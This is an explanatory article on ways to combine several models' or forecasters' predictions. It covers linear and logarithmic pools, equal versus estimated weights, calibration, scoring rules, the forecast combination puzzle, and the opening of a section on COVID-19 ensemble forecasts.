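# Combining specialist models' predictions: equal weights, unequal weights, and when simple averaging fails

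## How several predictions become one: weights, pools and calibration

Combining predictions means using a formula, called a combination rule, to turn several models' probabilities for the same event into one. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) introduces the problem with a meteorologist who must give the governor of Florida a single probability that a hurricane will hit Miami, when three weather models give 10%, 25% and 70%.

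The models are often specialists, meaning that each learned from, or has information about, only one part of the inputs it may be asked about. That part is the model's domain, a kind of data with its own distribution, such as book reviews or court opinions. A model that learned to recognise negative reviews from book reviews will still output a probability for a review of a kettle, but its training gives little reason to trust that probability. *Reliable Fusion of Conflicting Experts* (2026) studies specialists in medicine, physics and computer science. It groups ten tasks from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, into these three domains, with one expert for each, and tests whether fusing the experts' outputs improves accuracy and, separately, calibration.

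Combining specialists helps when nobody knows which domain a new input belongs to, or when the input straddles two. It also helps because the specialists' errors differ and can partly cancel. Pooling the data behind the models and making one prediction from all of it would be better still. *Combining predictive distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2013) calls this the ideal strategy and cites earlier work on why it is almost never possible: there is too much data, companies keep theirs confidential, and human experts cannot always say what their opinions rest on. The remaining option is to combine the outputs, which usually contain much less information than the data.

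### Two ways to average

The linear pool is a weighted arithmetic mean. If n models give probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and the weights w₁ to wₙ are not negative and sum to one, then

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The survey *Forecast combinations* (2022) traces this rule back at least to a 1961 paper by Stone. Gneiting and Ranjan call it the prevalent method.

The logarithmic pool is a weighted geometric mean, rescaled so that the probabilities of all outcomes sum to one. For outcome j,

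p(j) = c × p₁(j)^w₁ × p₂(j)^w₂ × … × pₙ(j)^wₙ

where c is the rescaling constant. For a yes-or-no event there is an easier way to compute it. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The logarithmic pool takes the weighted mean of the models' log-odds and converts the result back into a probability.

Suppose three equally weighted specialists give probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5 for the same event. The linear pool averages the probabilities, which gives 1.9/3, or about 0.633. The logarithmic pool averages the log-odds. The odds are 9, 1 and 1, so the log-odds are 2.197, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.732, which corresponds to odds of 2.08 and a probability of about 0.675. In the governor's hurricane example, the linear pool gives 35% and the logarithmic pool gives about 31%.

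These differences are small because none of the numbers is extreme. The linear and logarithmic pools differ more when a forecast is close to 0 or 1. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives the example of 0.001 and 0.5, which have an arithmetic mean of 0.25 but a logarithmic pool of about 0.03. The gap can be larger with three possible outcomes. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives an example in which one forecaster almost rules out the first outcome, another almost rules out the second, and each splits the remaining probability evenly between the other two outcomes. The linear pool gives the third outcome, the only one that neither forecaster considers very unlikely, a probability of 49.98%, while the logarithmic pool gives it about 94.6%.

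In a logarithmic pool, any model with a positive weight can veto an outcome by giving it probability zero, because the pool multiplies the models' probabilities, each raised to a power set by its weight. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) lists the lack of such a veto as a disadvantage of the linear pool. With specialists, this lack is at least as often an advantage, because a model far outside its domain can output 0.001 for no good reason, and the linear pool limits the damage to that model's share of the weight.

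### Where the weights come from

Equal weights give every model 1/n and need no data about past performance. They were used in the sums above.

Hand-set weights come from judgement or a simple formula, such as weighting each model in proportion to its accuracy. Someone who trusts the first specialist more might choose 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The linear pool is then 0.54 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.74, and the logarithmic pool is about 0.789. Putting all the weight on the first specialist gives 0.9 under either pool, which amounts to selecting one model instead of combining them.

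Learned weights are those that would have given the smallest error on past cases with known outcomes. Fitting them takes many cases, because with only one the weights depend entirely on its outcome. If the specialists gave 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5 and the event happened, the best-fitting weights are 1, 0 and 0. If it did not happen, the best fit gives the first specialist a weight of 0. Even with a longer record, the fitted weights contain estimation error, which can reduce accuracy more than fitting improves it. The target of the fit also matters, because weights fitted to rank cases can do so very well and still give poor probabilities. *When Are Predictions Enough?* (2026) compares a uniform average, which needs no fitting, with an average of separately calibrated outputs and with fitted weights that must sum to one. The fitted weights maximise AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores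 above a random negative one.

All of these weights are fixed, meaning they stay the same for every input. Input-dependent weights are recomputed for each one, often by a separate model called the gate. The gate takes the input and outputs one weight per specialist, and the combined prediction is the weighted sum of the specialists' outputs, as in *Multi-Modal Tumor Survival Prediction via Graph-Guided Mixture of Experts* (2026). Suppose a gate gives an input probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 of belonging to the three domains, and these serve as the weights. The linear pool is 0.74, as it was with the hand-set weights. On the next input, the gate may output 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, while the hand-set weights would stay the same.

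Weights can also depend on the predictions themselves. *OverdoseMoE* (Li, Pandey and colleagues, 2026), a system that predicts opioid overdoses from patients' diagnosis histories, uses the entropy of each model's prediction, a measure of uncertainty that peaks at a probability of 0.5. One component of its scheme weights each model by e^(−entropy), divided by the sum of these values over the models. For predictions of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, this gives weights of about 0.42, 0.29 and 0.29, a linear pool of 0.668 and a logarithmic pool of 0.715. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) points out that a linear pool whose weights adapt in this way is no longer linear in the predictions. The formula also gives more weight to extreme predictions whether or not they are accurate, so a specialist that is overconfident outside its domain gains weight on cases where its weight should fall.

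*OverdoseMoE* compares different weights on the same three language models, which differ in size and training rather than in domain. The system averages the models' logits (the raw scores behind the probabilities), which amounts to a logarithmic pool. Li and colleagues tried equal weights; preset weights of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20, with an optional adjustment for each patient; and weights computed from each model's past performance and its entropy for the patient at hand. They measured AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve, here on a scale to 100), which shows how well a model ranks the patients who went on to overdose above the rest. On 7,866 held-out patients, the three versions scored 25.01, 25.17 and 24.97, while the best single model scored 24.47. On patients from a different hospital system, equal weights scored 13.96, ahead of both unequal versions (13.07 and 13.87) but slightly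 behind one of the single models (14.11). Only 55 of those patients overdosed, so that order is weak evidence. Still, neither set of results suggests that the more elaborate weights helped much.

### Calibration and sharpness

For a yes-or-no event, if the weights are nonnegative and sum to one, either pool gives a result between the lowest and highest of the models' probabilities. Without this constraint, the linear pool can exceed 1. In the example, weights of 1, 1 and 1 would give 1.9. The constraint does not make the result calibrated.

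Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, in *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, call a method calibrated if events given probability p occur with relative frequency p. For example, it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast of rain. The predictions and weights alone can't show whether a combined prediction is calibrated, because the same numbers can arise in different situations. If the two specialists at 0.5 output 0.5 whenever an input lies outside their domains, and the first, at 0.9, is calibrated and in its own domain, then the event happens 90% of the time and the equal-weight answer of 0.633 is far too low. If instead all three have relevant evidence, and it is evenly balanced for the two at 0.5, then 0.633 may or may not be about right.

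A perfectly calibrated model can still fail to distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) describes two equally common kinds of case, one in which the event happens 90% of the time and one in which it happens 10% of the time. A model that always predicts 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, because the event happens in half of all cases, but it can't tell the two kinds apart. It lacks sharpness, which is how far predictions lie from the base rate (the overall frequency of the event) towards 0 or 1.

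In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) recommend maximising sharpness subject to calibration. Calibration comes first because anyone can make forecasts sharper by pushing them towards 0 and 1. They stress that sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so it can be measured before the outcomes are known, while measuring calibration requires a record of both forecasts and outcomes.

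### Two scores

The Brier score and log loss each summarize a record of forecasts in one number, and lower is better for both. Let p be the forecast probability of an event, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is the mean of (p − y)² over all cases. Log loss is the mean of the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, which is −ln p if the event happened and −ln(1 − p) if it did not. Both scores are proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

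The table gives both scores for the rules worked out above.

| Combination rule | Result | Brier, event happens | Brier, it does not | Log loss, event happens | Log loss, it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, equal weights | 0.633 | 0.134 | 0.401 | 0.457 | 1.003 |
| Linear pool, entropy-based weights | 0.668 | 0.110 | 0.446 | 0.404 | 1.102 |
| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | 0.675 | 0.105 | 0.456 | 0.393 | 1.125 |
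| Linear pool, weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.740 | 0.068 | 0.548 | 0.301 | 1.347 |
| All weight on the first specialist | 0.900 | 0.010 | 0.810 | 0.105 | 2.303 |

On a single case, the rule that gives the highest probability scores best if the event happens, and the rule that gives the lowest scores best if it doesn't, so comparing the rules takes a run of similar cases. If the event happens in a fraction q of those cases, a forecast p has an expected Brier score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), and the best rule is the one whose forecast is closest to q. Trusting the first specialist alone (0.9) beats the equal-weight linear pool (0.633) when q is above 0.767, the midpoint of the two forecasts, and loses to it when q is below that.

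The Brier score rewards both calibration and sharpness. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that the expected score is the sum of a penalty for miscalibration, a penalty for information in the model's input that is lost in its output, and a remainder that no model with the same input could avoid. The constant forecast of 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25, of which miscalibration contributes zero, lost information 0.16, and the unavoidable remainder 0.09.

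Log loss penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. If an event happens after a forecast of 0.01, the Brier score is 0.980 and the log loss is 4.6. After a forecast of 0.001, the Brier score is only slightly higher, at 0.998, but the log loss is 6.9. Neyman and Roughgarden argue that someone who cares about such differences when scoring forecasts should also care about them when combining forecasts, and they derive a matching pool for each proper score. The Brier score pairs with the linear pool and log loss with the logarithmic pool.

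Matching the pool to the score helps in learning weights, because the score is then a concave function of the weights and a search cannot get stuck on a false peak. Neyman and Roughgarden prove that, with a matched pool and bounded scores, adjusting the weights slightly after each outcome does almost as well as using the best fixed weights chosen in hindsight. The shortfall over T rounds grows only in proportion to the square root of T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

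### What averaging guarantees

Averaging has one general guarantee for squared error, and it takes a few lines to derive. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, obtained it for networks that predict a number, and it holds equally for probabilities. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) sets out the steps. Let p be the linear pool of p₁ to pₙ. Each model's error splits into the pool's error and the model's distance from the pool:

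y − pᵢ = (y − p) − (pᵢ − p)

Square both sides, multiply by wᵢ and add up over the models. Because the weights sum to one, the result is

Σ wᵢ(y − pᵢ)² = (y − p)² + Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − p)² − 2(y − p) Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − p)

The last sum is zero, since p is itself the weighted mean of the pᵢ. Rearranging gives

(y − p)² = Σ wᵢ(y − pᵢ)² − Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − p)²

The squared error of the average equals the specialists' mean squared error minus their spread, which is their mean squared distance from the average. With equal weights, the average is 0.633. If the event happens, the three specialists' squared errors are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.25, with a mean of 0.17. Their squared distances from the average are 0.071, 0.018 and 0.018, with a mean of 0.036. The difference is 0.134, which matches the table. If the event does not happen, the specialists' mean squared error is 0.437, the spread is still 0.036, and the average's squared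 error is 0.401.

Since the spread cannot be negative, the average's error is never larger than the members' mean error on any case. It is smaller whenever members with positive weight disagree. The spread does not depend on the outcome y, so, as Krogh and Vedelsby noted, one can estimate it from cases whose outcomes are still unknown.

More disagreement helps only if the members don't lose too much accuracy. If one of the 0.5s is replaced with 0.1 and the event happens, the spread triples to 0.107, but the members' mean error rises from 0.17 to 0.357 and the average's error rises from 0.134 to 0.25. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, treat diversity as something to trade off rather than maximise.

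The same trade-off explains why the best weights need not follow the models' individual accuracy. Krogh and Vedelsby showed that a model can be so inaccurate, or so similar to the others, that its best weight is zero. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, found this pattern among five language models forecasting 113 yes-or-no questions about world events. They combined five forecasts per question and tried all 101 allocations that took no more than three from any one model. The best allocation took two forecasts from a model fine-tuned for forecasting, one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, and none from Kimi K2.5. Grok 4 was only third in accuracy on its own, yet leaving it out hurt accuracy the most, because its forecasts resembled the others' least. They chose and scored this allocation on the same questions, so it shows which weights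 would have been best in hindsight, not how well weights learned beforehand would have performed.

Wood and colleagues complain that people often wrongly cite the identity as the reason why all ensembles work. It holds for squared error and the arithmetic mean. For log loss, the exact counterpart holds for the logarithmic pool. In the example, if the event happens, the members' mean log loss is 0.497 and the pool's is 0.393, and the gap of 0.105 is again a measure of disagreement that does not depend on the outcome. A linear pool scored by log loss is still never worse than the members' mean, but the size of its advantage depends on the outcome. If forecasts are scored only by whether they fall on the right side of 0.5, the average can do worse than the members do on average. For example, if three models give 0.55, 0.55 and 0.1 for an event that happens, two of them are on the right side,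 but the average of all three, 0.4, is on the wrong side.

The identity doesn't guarantee calibration either. *Combining probability forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010) proved that a weighted average of distinct calibrated forecasts is itself uncalibrated, no matter how much it reduces the squared error.

The guarantee is only that the average's squared error will be no larger than the members' mean squared error, and the best member may still do much better. This is useful when the models are of similar quality, but it can be nearly useless for specialists, because most of them may be outside their domains on any given input. Suppose one of ten specialists has relevant information and gives a probability of 0.9 to an event that happens, while the other nine give 0.5. The members' mean squared error is 0.226. The equal-weight average is 0.54, which has a squared error of 0.212, so the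 guarantee holds, but the informed specialist's squared error is only 0.01.

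## Economic forecasts: why estimated weights often lose to equal weights

Professional economic forecasters read the same official statistics and use similar methods, so their errors are similar and few of them are far better than the rest. This is nearly the opposite of the case in which only one of ten specialists has relevant information. Most of their forecasts are single numbers, such as next quarter's growth rate, rather than probabilities, but the linear pool works the same way. Economists have compared equal weights with learned weights, which they call estimated weights, for more than fifty years, and equal weights have produced more accurate forecasts surprisingly often.

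### From airline passengers to a puzzle

The comparison goes back to *The Combination of Forecasts* (Bates and Granger, 1969), which used two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers. Bates and Granger argued against the usual practice of keeping the better forecast and discarding the other, because the discarded forecast nearly always contains some independent information, either from other variables or from a different assumption about how the variables are related. They tried several formulas for setting the weights from both forecasts' past errors, and found that the combination could have a lower mean squared error than either forecast alone. Barnard (1963) had already given an example in which a simple average beat both of the forecasts it combined, but according to *Combining Forecasts* (Wallis, 2011), Bates and Granger were the first to analyse the problem in general.

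Twenty years later, *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989) reviewed more than 200 publications. The results showed almost unanimously that combining improves accuracy, and simple methods often did well against complicated ones. One of the studies, the M-competition, applied many forecasting methods to 1,001 economic series and tested two ways of combining them. Both combinations did well, and the simple average did better.

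Stock and Watson (2004), in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*, used quarterly data from 1959 to 1999 with up to 73 predictors per country. Forecasts from single predictors were unstable over time and across countries, and on average did worse than an autoregression, which forecasts a series from its own past values. Combinations often beat the autoregression. The most successful combinations, such as the mean, reacted least to each forecast's recent performance. Stock and Watson named this pattern the forecast combination puzzle.

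Estimated weights often give worse forecasts than equal weights. This is puzzling because equal weights are always among the options when weights are fitted. Estimated weights therefore cannot do worse than equal weights on the cases used for fitting, only on new cases.

### The best weight for two forecasts

Let y₁ and y₂ be two unbiased forecasts of a quantity μ, meaning that each is right on average. Their errors have variances σ₁² and σ₂² and correlation ρ. If the first forecast gets weight w and the second gets 1 − w, the combination is also unbiased, so its expected squared error is its error variance:

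V(w) = w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

Plotted against w, this is a U-shaped curve. Setting its derivative to zero gives the lowest point:

w* = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

The denominator is the variance of the difference between the two forecasts, var(y₁ − y₂), or D for short.

Suppose the error variances are 1 and 1.5 and the correlation is 0.5. Then ρσ₁σ₂ is 0.612, D is 1.275, and the best weight on the first forecast is 0.888/1.275, or about 0.70. The error variance is 1 for the first forecast alone, 0.931 for equal weights and 0.882 for the best weight. Equal weights therefore achieve more than half of the improvement over the first forecast that the best weight achieves.

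If the errors were uncorrelated, the formula would weight each forecast in inverse proportion to its error variance, giving weights of 0.6 and 0.4 here. Positive correlation shifts weight towards the more accurate forecast, because the other then adds less new information. Once the correlation exceeds the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger, here 0.816, the best weight on the second forecast is negative. At a correlation of 0.9, the best weights are 1.35 and −0.35, and the combination can lie outside the range of the two forecasts.

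### What estimation costs

The curve has a convenient second form:

V(w) = V(w*) + (w − w*)² × D

The penalty for a wrong weight is its squared distance from the best weight, multiplied by D. Equal weights are 0.196 from the best weight, so their penalty is 0.196² × 1.275 = 0.049, which is the gap between 0.931 and 0.882.

Nobody knows the true variances and correlation, so an analyst has to estimate w* from past errors, and a different stretch of history would have given a different answer. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, therefore treat the weight as a random quantity. If it is independent of the forecasts being combined, its randomness adds var(w) × var(y₁ − y₂) to the error variance. When the estimates are right on average, the two options compare as follows:

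- estimated weight: V(w*) + var(w) × D
- equal weights: V(w*) + (w* − ½)² × D

D multiplies both penalties, so it doesn't affect which is larger. Equal weights are better when the standard deviation of the estimated weight exceeds the distance between the best weight and one half, about 0.2 here. If the estimate could easily be 0.45 in one sample and 0.95 in another, the analyst does better with equal weights.

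The number of past forecasts needed for a fitted weight to beat equal weights follows from the standard formula for the variance of a regression coefficient. Least squares estimates the weight w as the coefficient in a regression of μ − y₂ on y₁ − y₂. With T past cases, the variance of that coefficient is about V(w*)/(T × D), so estimation error adds about V(w*)/T to the expected squared error, or 0.882/T in the example. This exceeds the possible gain of 0.049 when T is below about 18. For a quarterly forecast, 18 cases take four and a half years to collect. With 100 cases, estimation error adds only 0.009, and the fitted weight achieves about four fifths of the possible gain.

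Estimating weights adds more error as the number of forecasts grows. For m forecasts, *Combining Forecasts* (Elliott and Liao, 2025) puts the increase in expected squared error at a fraction (m − 1)/T, which matches the two-forecast result. For ten forecasters with 40 quarters of shared history, the increase would be 9/40, or 22.5%. This is a best case, because it assumes that the variances and correlations never change.

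It also leaves out that analysts usually estimate the weights from the same data as the forecasts, so the two are not independent. Claeskens and colleagues show that the combination is then biased by the covariance between w and y₁ − y₂, even if both forecasts are unbiased. The combination is not guaranteed to beat equal weights, or even the individual forecasts.

They measured the effects in a simulation with a million runs per setting. Each run generated a series in which every value depended on the two before it. One forecast used only the latest value, the other used only the value before that, and they estimated the weight from 30 observations. When the forecasts were about equally accurate, estimating the weight instead of using equal weights raised the error variance from 1.032 to 1.067. In the setting where their accuracy differed most, it lowered the error variance from 2.706 to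 2.284. Equal weights did worse there than the better forecast alone, which had an error variance of 2.316.

The simulation also included a simpler fitted weight, calculated from the two error variances without the correlation. In the balanced setting, where there was little to gain, it scored 1.034 and lost almost no accuracy. In the lopsided setting, it scored 2.320 and captured most of the much larger possible gain.

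### Estimation error, small gains and shifting relationships

In *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Smith and Wallis (2009) attribute the puzzle to estimation error in the weights, and support this with a simulation and a reanalysis of an earlier study by Stock and Watson. In one example from that study, they judged the simple average's advantage too small to matter in practice. They also endorsed the common advice to ignore correlations when estimating weights. In the worked example, doing so gives the weight of 0.6 and an error variance of 0.894, achieving three quarters of the possible gain. Clemen traces the advice to a 1974 comparison by Newbold and Granger, in which weights that depended on estimated correlations performed poorly. Clemen and Winkler (1986) argue that economic forecasts are especially prone to this problem because estimates of how errors vary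 together are unstable without a lot of data, and more so when the errors are highly correlated.

Estimation error can explain the puzzle only if it outweighs the gain from using optimal weights. Elliott (2011), in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, therefore asked how large that gain could be. In the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey of forecasts for the US economy, only one of 1,229 pairs of real GDP forecasters had negatively correlated errors, and most pairs had similar error variances. Elliott then assumed equal variances and ruled out negative correlations and negative weights. Under those conditions, the error variance of a simple average is at most 11% above the minimum possible for three forecasts and 25% above it for four.

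In the worst case for three forecasts, each error has a variance of 1, the first two errors are uncorrelated, and the third has a correlation of 0.5 with each of them. The average of all three forecasts then has an error variance of 5/9, or 0.556, while the average of the first two has 0.5. The third forecast adds no information beyond the other two, but equal weighting still gives it a third of the weight. Economic forecasters rarely make uncorrelated errors, and if the first two errors had a correlation of 0.4, the gap would fall below 5%.

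Elliott also fitted weights for 9,015 trios of forecasters, using the first two thirds of each trio's shared record and testing on the rest. The simple average was more accurate for 64% of the trios. Elliott and Liao repeated this with 6,648 trios that had more than 40 quarters in common, whereas Elliott had required only 15, and the simple average was more accurate for about half of them. Longer records should help fitted weights, which is consistent with this difference, but the two studies also cover different years. The trios overlap heavily, so neither study amounts to thousands of independent tests.

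For larger groups, Elliott and Liao drew correlations at random under similar restrictions. In the vast majority of draws, the best weights improved on equal weights by less than 5%. With seven forecasts and 100 past cases, having to estimate the weights makes the combination 6% worse, which outweighs the possible gain in almost all draws. With 200 cases the loss is 3%, which still outweighs the gain in 90% of draws. These results depend on the assumption of equal variances, which suits a survey in which poor forecasters tend to drop out but not a pool that mixes good models with bad ones.

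Both accounts assume that the best weights stay the same, so enough past data would eventually give good estimates of them. Elliott and Liao point out that if the best weights change over time, a regression estimates their past average instead of their current values. Using only recent data excludes outdated cases but leaves fewer cases to learn from, and modelling the change adds more parameters to estimate. The unstable predictors in Stock and Watson's study fit this account well. A model that did best before a recession may have done so because of conditions that have since ended.

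*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) attributes part of the puzzle to how researchers test for it. The usual tests of whether one combination is more accurate than another assume that the test statistic follows a normal distribution. That assumption fails for fitted combinations, and the tests often miss real differences. More efficient ways of estimating the combination avoid the problem where they are feasible. This could explain why many studies find no significant advantage for fitted weights. It explains less well why equal weights often have the lower measured error, as they did for most of Elliott's trios.

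These explanations lead to different advice. If estimation error is the only problem, a longer record solves it, but if relationships shift, adding old cases can make the weights worse. And if the possible gain is only a few per cent, even perfect weights may not be worth the effort of finding them.

### When equal weights are exactly best

For two forecasts with equal error variances, the formula gives w* = ½ for any correlation below 1. For more than two, equal variances and the same correlation between every pair are sufficient for equal weights to be optimal, but not necessary. Elliott gives the full condition, which uses a square table of the errors' variances and covariances, with one row per forecast. Equal weights are optimal if and only if every row has the same sum.

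A row's sum is the covariance between that forecast's error and the total error of the group. If every row has the same sum, shifting a little weight from one forecast to another, starting from equal weights, does not change the error variance to first order. The variance has only one minimum, so equal weights must give it.

Forecasts can meet this condition without being equally accurate. Suppose two forecasts each have an error variance of 1 and their errors have a covariance of 0.8, while a third has an error variance of 1.5 and a covariance of 0.3 with each of the others. The first two rows of the covariance matrix each add up to 1 + 0.8 + 0.3 = 2.1, and the third adds up to 0.3 + 0.3 + 1.5 = 2.1, so each forecast should get a third of the weight. The third forecast is the least accurate, but it gets the same weight because its errors are the least like the others'.

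Real forecasts will seldom have exactly equal row sums, but equal weights lose very little accuracy when the sums are close, because the curve is flat near its lowest point. Elliott also shows that the difference between equal and best weights vanishes as the number of forecasts grows, provided that no common pattern dominates the forecasts' errors, apart from a shock that affects them all equally.

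"Best" here means best among weighted averages. Wallis, building on an argument by Granger, shows that when forecasters share some information and each also has some private information, no weights that sum to one can recover the ideal forecast.

### Shrinking the weights and dropping poor forecasts

An analyst can also compromise between estimated and equal weights. Shrinkage pulls each fitted weight part of the way towards equality. For two forecasts, the shrunken weight is

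½ + λ(ŵ − ½)

where ŵ is the fitted weight and λ lies between 0 (equal weights) and 1 (no shrinkage). Shrinking reduces the random variation in the weight but introduces a bias towards one half. In the worked example with 18 past cases, equal weights and the fitted weight both have an expected error variance of about 0.931. Setting λ to ½ gives 0.907, because halving the distance from ½ cuts the variance of the weight to a quarter, while the remaining bias costs only a quarter of the full penalty for equal weights. Together these come to half of the original 0.049.

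The example could use the best λ only because the true variances were known. In general, the best λ is (w* − ½)² divided by the sum of (w* − ½)² and var(ŵ), so it depends on the weight the analyst is trying to estimate. Still, as the record grows, var(ŵ) falls and the best λ approaches 1, so the combination should rely more on the estimated weight. Diebold and Pauly proposed methods of this kind in 1990. Elliott notes that these methods use the same λ for every forecast, so they cannot pull one weight strongly towards equality while leaving another alone.

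This matters when the pool contains a bad forecast. If the worked example included a third forecast with an error variance of 6 and errors unrelated to the others, the error variance of the equal-weight average would rise from 0.931 to 1.08, worse than that of the first forecast alone. The best weight for the third forecast is about 0.13, which is closer to zero than to a third. Seeing that this forecast is far worse than the others also takes much less data than estimating three weights precisely. Dropping the poor forecasts and averaging the rest is a crude kind of learned weighting, in which each forecast gets either no weight or an equal share.

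Elliott's version of this idea, best subset averaging, takes the simple average of every group of two or more forecasts and keeps the group whose average had the lowest past error. It was the most accurate of three methods in 27% of the survey trios, compared with 45% for equal weights and 28% for fully fitted weights. But it was the least accurate in only 12%, compared with 29% for equal weights and 59% for fully fitted weights.

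Elliott and Liao compared the methods in simulations with 100 past cases. In one design with five forecasts, the ideal combination averaged two and ignored the other three. Knowing those ideal weights in advance gave a mean squared error of 1.375. Best subset averaging scored 1.395, fitted weights 1.431, shrinkage 1.482 and equal weights 1.491. In another design, the ideal combination averaged four of the five. Shrinkage (1.209) and equal weights (1.210) then did better than best subset averaging (1.233) and fitted weights (1.237), because searching for the right subset also adds estimation error. Both designs suit the subset method, since the ideal weights always average some subset.

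Weights can also sensibly be shrunk towards a target other than equality. Vassend (2026), in *A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions*, considers models that are weighted using the same data they were fitted to. A model that has overfitted that data looks more accurate than it is. Vassend estimates how much each model's apparent accuracy overstates its real accuracy, and shrinks the weights towards a set that penalises this overstatement. Shrinking them towards equal weights instead gave much worse predictions in a regression experiment. Stacking, a standard method that learns weights by checking each model on data left out of its fitting, also did poorly with small datasets. Overstated accuracy is less of a concern with survey forecasts, because people make them before anyone knows the outcome.

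### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, ran the comparison on two pools of forecasters. The first was the Survey of Professional Forecasters from 2000 to mid-2025, with forecasts for the current and next quarter. The survey's membership changes over time, and the test used only the 16 quarters before each forecast as history. The second pool was teams in the M5 competition, which forecast Walmart's daily sales. The same teams forecast all 154 sales series, and Su and colleagues learned the weights from 21 days and tested them on the following seven.

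The table shows the percentage by which each method reduced the forecast error relative to equal weights. The error is the root mean squared error divided by that of a naive forecast that repeats the last value. Negative numbers mean equal weights were more accurate.

| Method | GDP growth | Change in unemployment | Consumer price inflation | Walmart sales (15 teams) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights inverse to past error variance | −0.3 | +4.2 | −3.7 | +1.0 |
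| The same, adjusted for one correlation shared by all pairs | −0.5 | −0.4 | −2.2 | +2.3 |
| Equal weights for forecasters who improved past averages | −1.1 | −48.3 | −5.0 | +0.9 |
| Unconstrained regression weights | −71.7 | −67.1 | −42.9 | −166.3 |
| Su and colleagues' method | +4.1 | +5.7 | +2.5 | +4.5 |

The puzzle appears in the economic survey, where the three methods in the top rows did worse than equal weights in eight of nine comparisons. On the Walmart data, all three beat equal weights by small margins. Su and colleagues suggest that the survey's changing membership makes past accuracy a poorer guide to future accuracy. The very large loss for unemployment came entirely from forecasts for the current quarter, where the method's error was 2.619, compared with 0.814 for equal weights. For the next quarter, it did slightly better than equal weights.

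Regression weights did badly on the Walmart data when there were about as many weights as past cases. With 20 teams and 21 days of history, their error was 2.314, more than six times the simple mean's 0.354. Picking the single team with the best recent record for each series did much better, but with 15 teams it was still 13% worse than averaging. The simple mean's error rose as the pool grew, from 0.348 with the top five teams to 0.368 with the top 50, which agrees with the advice to drop weak forecasters before averaging. However, Su and colleagues took the top teams from the official leaderboard, so their choice benefited from hindsight.

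Their own method beat equal weights in every column. It starts from weights based on past accuracy and lowers the weight of any forecast far from the current average. Performance in earlier periods determines the balance between the two. The improvements were statistically significant for unemployment and inflation but fell just short of the usual 5% threshold for GDP growth. The gains of 2.5% to 5.7% are modest, consistent with Elliott's analysis.

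Training a neural network to learn the combination directly has not solved the puzzle either. In *The Simulacrum* (2026), the network Neural-Puzzle combines two standard kinds of time-series model, ARIMA and exponential smoothing, without first producing separate forecasts and then fitting weights to them. On the Monash archive, a public collection of benchmark series, it beat the corresponding single-model networks and the best earlier models on almost every dataset. But it beat a plain average of the two single-model networks only about 49% to 59% of the time, depending on the dataset.

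*Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) pooled seasonal and subseasonal weather forecasts, each a full probability distribution for the time until an event. The equal-weight linear pool clearly did worse than most of the other combinations, both in simulations and on real data. Only two sources needed weights, so there was little to estimate. Even so, in some scenarios the more complex combination methods generally did worse than the simpler ones.

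## COVID-19 forecasts: from the mean to the median to trained weights

In April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub began collecting weekly pandemic forecasts from universities, companies and government laboratories and combining them into a single forecast. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, used the result in its official forecasts. The hub's teams differed from economic forecasters in two ways that matter for weighting: some of their submissions were wrong by orders of magnitude, and a team could go from best to worst within a few weeks.

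Ray, Brooks and colleagues, who ran the ensemble, explain how these problems shaped the combination rule in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2022). They replaced an equal-weight mean with an equal-weight median in July 2020. In November 2021 they adopted learned ("trained") weights for forecasts of deaths. From January 2022 they capped each team's weight.

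### Quantiles and how to score them

Each team forecast the number of deaths that every state would report in each of the next four weeks. From July 2020, the hub also collected forecasts of cases. The teams expressed their uncertainty as quantiles. If a team's 0.9 quantile for a week is 300 deaths, the team gives a 90% probability to 300 deaths or fewer. The hub asked for 23 quantiles for deaths and seven for cases.

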